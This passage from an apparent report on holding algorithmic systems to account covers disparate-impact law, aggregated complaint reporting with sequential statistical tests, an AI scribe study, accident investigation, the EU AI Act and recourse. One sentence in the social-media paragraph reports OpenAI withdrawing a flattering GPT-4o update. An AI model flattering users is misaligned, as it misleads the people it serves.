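These steps change what agencies enforce, but they don't repeal statutes. The law firm Baker Donelson points out that an executive order generally doesn't change the law and that the courts have the final say. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and Arnall Golden Gregory, another law firm, notes that private claims remain available unless courts rule otherwise. States can also act, and in September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

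The Supreme Court may soon decide how much a good total counts in a discrimination case. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a lawsuit by parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, who say the county designed a race-neutral admissions policy for its selective schools to disadvantage Asian American children. The share of Asian American students fell after the policy changed, but lower courts dismissed the case because these students were still not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will consider whether a group that alleges intentional discrimination must show that it was disproportionately harmed. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could also affect employment law.

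### What this means for audits of group ratios

An employer whose software has an impact ratio of 0.63 is now unlikely to face action from the EEOC unless there are signs that it intended to discriminate. A rejected applicant could still sue, and a state could still take action. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which once used estimates of borrowers' race in its case against Ally Bank, now has much less use for them.

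A ratio alone may also carry less weight in court. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the June opinion that found the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional, would allow liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It sets three conditions:

1. The plaintiff must show that a specific practice caused the gap.
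2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it reasonably serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and similar procedures count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise.
3. The plaintiff must identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with a smaller gap.

Courts don't have to accept this reading, but an auditor can prepare for it. She can test each stage of the software separately, check whether its scores predict job performance, and run old applications through other versions to look for one that is equally accurate with a smaller gap. These steps would improve the audit even if the law had not changed. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the basic legal question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

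If courts accept that disparate impact is only a way of detecting intent, good totals could become more useful to employers. The majority in *Teal* acknowledged that a racially balanced workforce can be relevant to whether an employer meant to discriminate.

Fixing a bad ratio has also become riskier. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for keeping the results. The Office goes further and treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a vendor that adjusts its model to narrow a racial gap could be breaking the law, while one that repairs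 a fault for everyone would be on safer ground, even if the repair also narrows the gap.

Outside auditors may also have less data. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending employers' annual staff reports, whose totals by race and sex can show that a workforce differs sharply from others in the same industry.

Even under the June opinion, a practice could still lead to liability if it is arbitrary and has no plausible connection with the job. Rejecting a qualified nurse because her licence is a scanned image seems to fit that description. But she would have to show that the fault affected women, or another protected group, more than others. If men and women upload scans equally often, disparate-impact law can't help her, and she would need a right to contest the decision in her own case.

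## Reports, investigations and appeals by the people affected

The rejected nurse knows she has the right licence, so she could spot the mistake if the hospital told her why it had turned her down. A complaint might then get her an interview, but the hospital could treat it as one lost document. If forty nurses reported the same problem to someone who compared their accounts, that person would very likely notice the fault with scanned licences.

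Collecting reports from affected people about one system, and analysing them together to find patterns, is called *aggregated individual reporting*. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, set out how it could work. An administrator collects the reports, combines them as they come in, and decides what kind of pattern would lead to action. They give four examples:

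| System | Who runs the reporting | Who reports | What triggers action | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines (in use) | US health agencies | Patients, doctors, manufacturers | Unusually frequent reports of one side effect | Research, public warnings |
| A bank's lending algorithm (hypothetical) | A non-profit | Loan applicants | One group suffers more harm than others | Gathering evidence for a lawsuit |
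| AI note-taking in clinics (studied) | A hospital system | Clinicians | Repeated errors that matter for treatment | Feedback to the vendor, advice to clinicians |
| ChatGPT (hypothetical) | OpenAI | Users | Widespread dangerous behaviour | Return to an earlier version |

A developer that collects reports about its own system has the logs and can fix the system, but it can also hide embarrassing results. An outside organization can go to the press or the courts, but it sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money. In 2020 and 2021, the non-profit Mozilla used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the reported videos, and people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything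 as a result.

### How this differs from other records of failure

Several public databases list AI incidents. Most entries are news stories, such as one about a police force using banned facial recognition software, and they can involve any AI system in the world. An analyst can count the stories by type but can't learn much from them about how one product behaves. Bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, concern particular products, but companies usually fix each flaw separately and don't look for a pattern.

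Developers can also analyse chat logs automatically. Anthropic's tool Clio groups Claude conversations by topic and labels the groups, which can reveal unexpected uses. Unlike a report, it starts from all conversations rather than from someone's belief that something went wrong. For example, a log of the nurse's application would show a blank field, but only she could say that it should have been filled in.

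The people who run a reporting system can also collect complaints without learning from them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from analysing those complaints together, although the agency has long said that complaints inform its supervision. The researchers contrast this with the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), whose staff look for side effects that people report unusually often.

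People can also report faults informally on social media, as when users' posts led OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update. That fault affected almost everyone and produced funny screenshots. A fault that affects only a small group, such as nurses with scanned licences, is unlikely to get wide attention.

### Testing the reports as they arrive

An administrator who waits for a year of reports before analysing them may leave many people exposed to harm. But if she runs an ordinary 5% test after every report, she will sooner or later get a false alarm even if nothing is wrong. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, adapt methods that stay valid however often she looks. One of them works like a series of bets:

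1. The administrator lists the groups to watch, such as every combination of sex and age band, and finds each group's share μ of everyone who uses the system.
2. She chooses a factor β. The test asks whether a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of users.
3. Every group starts with a score of 1. When a report comes from a member of the group, she multiplies its score by 1 + λ(1 − βμ). When it comes from anyone else, she multiplies the score by 1 − λβμ. The stake λ lies between 0 and 1, and a formula adjusts it in the light of earlier reports.
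4. She raises the alarm for a group if its score reaches the number of groups divided by α, where α is the risk of any false alarm that she is willing to accept.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, β is 2 and λ stays at 1. Each report from the group multiplies its score by 1.8, and each other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is

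0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1,

so the bet is fair and the score has no tendency to grow. A score that starts at 1 under a fair bet has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching 290. With 29 groups, the chance that any of them ever does so is therefore at most 10%.

If the group instead sends half of the reports, its score grows by about 20% per report and typically reaches 290 after 31 reports. A smaller group needs more reports, even if it is over-represented by the same factor of five. A group that makes up 1% of users and sends 5% of the reports would need about 380.

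An alarm shows that a group is over-represented among the reports. To draw a conclusion about harm, the administrator also has to consider how readily its members report:

over-representation = relative rate of harm × relative number of reports per harm.

If a group sends at least 1.75 times its proportional share of reports, and makes at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average, it suffers harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. The test will miss a group that suffers harm twice as often as average but makes half as many reports per harm, because that group sends only its proportional share of reports.

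### Vaccine side effects and refused mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on a problem with a known answer. COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. The researchers took the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis, ordered them by arrival, and monitored 29 groups defined by age and sex, with α set to 10%.

With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. With β at 3, it flagged them on 5 April, after 80 reports. Two other tests raised their first alarms after 34 to 111 reports, although the fastest has only an approximate guarantee on its false alarm rate. Boys aged 12 to 17 were flagged later, after 241 to 612 reports, partly because American regulators didn't authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

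The researchers got these results by looking back, when they already knew which side effect to search for. Even without a vaccine, young men get myocarditis more often than most people, so over-representation alone doesn't prove that the vaccine was responsible. But investigators can use it to decide where to look, and 61 reports is a very small number for a national vaccination campaign.

The mortgage experiment was harder. It used about 183,000 refused applications to three large American lenders in 2019, covering 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. A refusal counted as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. Nobody had collected reports, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions: applicants with healthier finances were more likely to report, everyone refused a loan reported, or applicants with worse finances were more likely to report.

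| β | Healthier finances report more | Everyone reports | Worse finances report more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The table gives the number of reports before the betting test's first alarm, averaged over 100 random orderings. One of the orderings behind the 16,425 average produced no alarm within 40,000 reports. The first group the test flagged had, on average, suffered the harm at 1.65 to 1.98 times the overall rate, so the alarms mostly pointed to real problems.

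The other tests did less well. One never raised an alarm in the hardest setting. The fastest needed as few as 60 reports, but in one setting the groups it flagged first had suffered only 1.05 times the average harm. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it, which can be done without causing more false alarms. A non-profit with a few hundred reports could then detect a large gap, but might wait years to show that the gap was even larger.

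### An AI scribe in a hospital system

As of June 2026, Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The nearest thing is a study of an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the comments that doctors in a large US hospital system left in the product between June 2024 and October 2025.

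The product covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors, who left 467 comments. The researchers set aside 77 that had nothing to do with safety and grouped the other 390 by topic. The largest group, 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medication, including misspelled drug names and wrong doses. Others pointed out conditions the patient didn't have, or statements credited to the wrong person in the room.

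Dividing 72 by 50,123 would not give the rate of medication errors, because all the comments came from 55 doctors, one of whom wrote 151 of them. The other 415 doctors wrote none, and some of them may have corrected errors without mentioning them. The second-largest group of comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often. In a separate survey, some doctors thought that scribes made mistakes less likely because doctors can listen when they aren't typing.

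The study didn't include notes that doctors wrote themselves for comparison, and it didn't collect reports from patients. It found certain errors, so the hospital knew what to check, but it didn't measure how often they happen. The researchers grouped the comments only afterwards, so nobody was yet using them to raise alarms in real time.

### Silence, exaggeration and missing denominators

The most serious weakness of any reporting system is that people can't report a harm they don't know about, as was the case with New York's hiring law and with misled chatbot users. Telling applicants that software assessed them, and why it rejected them, would help. Some harms will still go unreported, so a lack of reports is not evidence that a system is safe.

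People who do know also differ in how readily they complain. The administrator can repeat the analysis under different assumptions about this, as in the formula above, and state which conclusions still hold. A better but more expensive method is to contact a random sample of people who didn't report and ask what happened to them. If the hospital called 50 of the 415 doctors who didn't report, it would learn a good deal about whether their silence meant they were satisfied.

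The test also needs a denominator, each group's share of the people exposed. For vaccines, the researchers had official figures on age and on sex but not on the two combined, so they estimated the combination by multiplying the shares. A non-profit watching a private lender may have only census figures, which describe residents rather than applicants. Even an accurate count of people can mislead if some groups use a system more than others. If a group makes up 10% of a chatbot's users but has 30% of the conversations, it will send about 30% of the reports even if the chatbot treats every group equally. A regulator could require companies to publish totals by group, which would cost little and solve much of this problem.

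Coordinated false reports are another danger. In the earlier example, ten fake reports in a row from one group would set off the alarm, because 1.8 to the tenth power exceeds 290. The guarantee against false alarms covers only those that arise by chance. An administrator can ask for an application number and check a sample of reports before acting, but each extra demand will put off some honest people, including those with most to lose from being identified. It seems sensible to make reporting easy and to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, with no penalty until somebody has examined the cases.

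### Investigating a single case

Aviation has long relied on reports and investigations. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American pilots and air traffic controllers, who might be less frank with the regulator that can punish them. After a serious accident, investigators preserve the wreckage and recordings, reconstruct what happened, and test each possible cause against the evidence. Under international rules, they investigate to prevent another accident, while the courts decide who is to blame.

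The same approach works for software. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

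The investigation showed how Uber's system put anyone crossing outside a crosswalk at risk, and Uber could fix the problem without knowing how many people that was. An audit of injuries per mile would have had to wait for more crashes, because one death is almost no evidence of the rate of fatal crashes.

Doctors can sometimes learn whether a drug caused harm from a single patient. If a rash disappears when she stops taking a drug and returns when she starts again, the drug is probably the cause. In a 2006 article in the *BMJ*, Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben argued that some single cases are conclusive, such as when doctors find a deposit of the drug itself in the patient's body. A comparison group could add little in such a case. Rerunning the nurse's application with her licence details typed in is a similar test of cause, provided the company has kept the version of the system that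 rejected her.

A single case can't show how common a fault is, and the worst cases are not typical. Investigators who know how a case ended may also see warnings that nobody could reasonably have noticed at the time. Studies of individual cases therefore work best when combined with analysis of many. Dai and colleagues note that suspicion about the COVID-19 vaccines began when doctors described individual patients with myocarditis, and analysis of many reports later confirmed that young men were most at risk.

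### Putting one person's case right

An investigation may prevent future mistakes without helping the person already harmed. That person needs *notice* that software played a part in the decision, an *explanation*, *review* by a human, *correction* of the mistake and, if correction comes too late, *compensation*. If any of the early steps fails, the person usually can't get to the later ones.

The quality of each step matters too. A letter saying "other candidates were a better match" gives the nurse an explanation she can't challenge, whereas she could answer "We found no licence in your application" in one line. A reviewer who sees only the software's record will find the same blank field, so he needs the original file and the authority to change the result. The hospital should also correct the results of other applicants with scanned licences, who may never have complained. If the job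 is gone, the hospital could offer the nurse an interview for the next one or pay her for the lost chance.

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, often with no human involved. The agency demanded repayment and heavy penalties, and took money from some people's wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. Many people missed the deadline to appeal because the agency had sent its notices to online accounts they no longer used. In 2022, after years of litigation, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

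### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives individuals some of these rights, but most of them will have little effect before December 2027. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties. Its preamble refers to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

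| Provision | What it does | Practical starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 85 | Anyone may complain about a breach of the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | People may ask for an explanation of certain decisions | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 73 | Providers must report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |

Article 113, which sets the AI Act's timetable, doesn't postpone Articles 73 and 86, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But both concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk start on the later dates. Until then, a provider or an employer can argue that the two articles don't yet cover any system. Systems intended for public authorities may take even longer, since FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as a deadline for their providers and users to comply.

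Under Article 85, a person who has grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the national *market surveillance authority*, the body that enforces it. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't entitle the person to a decision or a remedy. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), enforcement can in practice begin only once a country has set up its authority. An applicant rejected by faulty hiring software in late 2026 would also struggle to name a breach, because the duties that the software might breach have been postponed.

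The European Commission opened a separate complaints channel in July 2026 for the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. According to its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the channel is for companies that build on those models, so an ordinary user has to complain to the national authority.

Article 86 will let a person ask the organisation that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a system listed in Annex III (other than one for critical infrastructure) and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The nurse would probably qualify if she had applied to a European hospital. The article would entitle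 her to an explanation, but not to a review, a correction or compensation.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already lets people contest significant decisions made solely by automated means, ask for human intervention, correct inaccurate data and claim compensation for a breach. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR, since it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide that right. This may underrate the fact that Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person had the final say, as employers often insist a recruiter did. How much Article 86 helps will depend on how specific the explanations are. The consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that they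 must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

For serious incidents, Article 73 requires the provider to report to the authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

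This duty suits a single dramatic failure better than harm spread across many cases. In the earlier example of a region with 110 emergencies, ten of them caused by software, each emergency had a 9% chance of being one of those ten. A provider could review each case separately and decide that none showed a reasonable likelihood of a link to the software. The affected patients don't file these reports, so the law relies on the provider to notice the harm.

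### When no change would help

Some people want to know how to get a different decision, without claiming that the first one was a mistake. In machine learning, *recourse* means the changes a person could make to get a better decision from the same model. In 2019, Berk Ustun and colleagues developed a way to search for such changes. Unlike an appeal, recourse doesn't challenge the decision or the model.

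Recourse doesn't always exist. Suppose a lender awards two points for a steady income, two for a year without missed payments and three for ten years of credit history, and approves anyone with five. A 20-year-old with no points can earn at most four, because she is too young to have ten years of credit history. Advice to avoid missed payments would accurately reflect the model's scoring, but following it wouldn't get her approved.

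In 2024, Avni Kothari, Ustun and colleagues tested whether models left people with no route to approval. For each person, they listed every combination of features the person could reach and checked whether the model would approve any of them. In models trained on standard consumer finance data, some people had no route to approval. The number depended on the model and on which changes the researchers counted as possible, so there is no single rate for lending in general. They also found that existing methods for suggesting changes could recommend impossible ones or miss changes that would have worked.

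An auditor could use this check on any model she can query, and it covers each person separately, so no one's result is lost in an average. It doesn't show whether the refusal was right. A lender may have good reason to refuse someone who can't change the result this year, and the nurse was wrongly rejected despite having perfect recourse (typing in the licence details). Recourse can also expire if the lender updates its model while the applicant is still paying off a debt.

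### Reading an appeal rate

YouTube publishes unusually clear figures on appeals against Content ID, its automated copyright system. The software compares uploaded videos with files supplied by copyright holders, and a match can block a video or send its advertising income to someone else. In the first half of 2021, YouTube counted about 722 million claims, almost all of them automatic. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million (0.5%) and won 60% of those disputes.

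If the disputes all ended correctly, 2.2 million claims were wrong and 1.5 million were right. Nobody examined the other 718 million, so the share of wrong claims could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.8%. The figures therefore don't establish that 99.5% of claims were right, as a company could argue from the 0.5%, or that most were wrong, as a critic could argue from the 60%.

Uploaders who have a strong case or earn a living from their videos are more likely to dispute a claim, while others may fear that losing will put their account at risk. The people who dispute claims are therefore not a random sample, and YouTube's totals don't show which kinds of uploader gave up. A dispute can also succeed when the claim was correct, because a claim lapses if the copyright holder doesn't respond within 30 days. A fall in appeals could mean that there were fewer mistakes or that a longer form put people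 off.

Appeals reveal particular mistakes, and reading the successful ones together can show what went wrong. To estimate how common mistakes are, someone has to check decisions that nobody contested, as Michigan eventually did. A random sample is enough. If a reviewer checked 400 randomly chosen undisputed claims and found eight wrong, the error rate would be about 2%, with a plausible range of 1% to 4%. For YouTube, that would mean between 7 million and 29 million wrong but undisputed claims in six months. The reviewer could correct only those eight unless she also worked out what they had in common.
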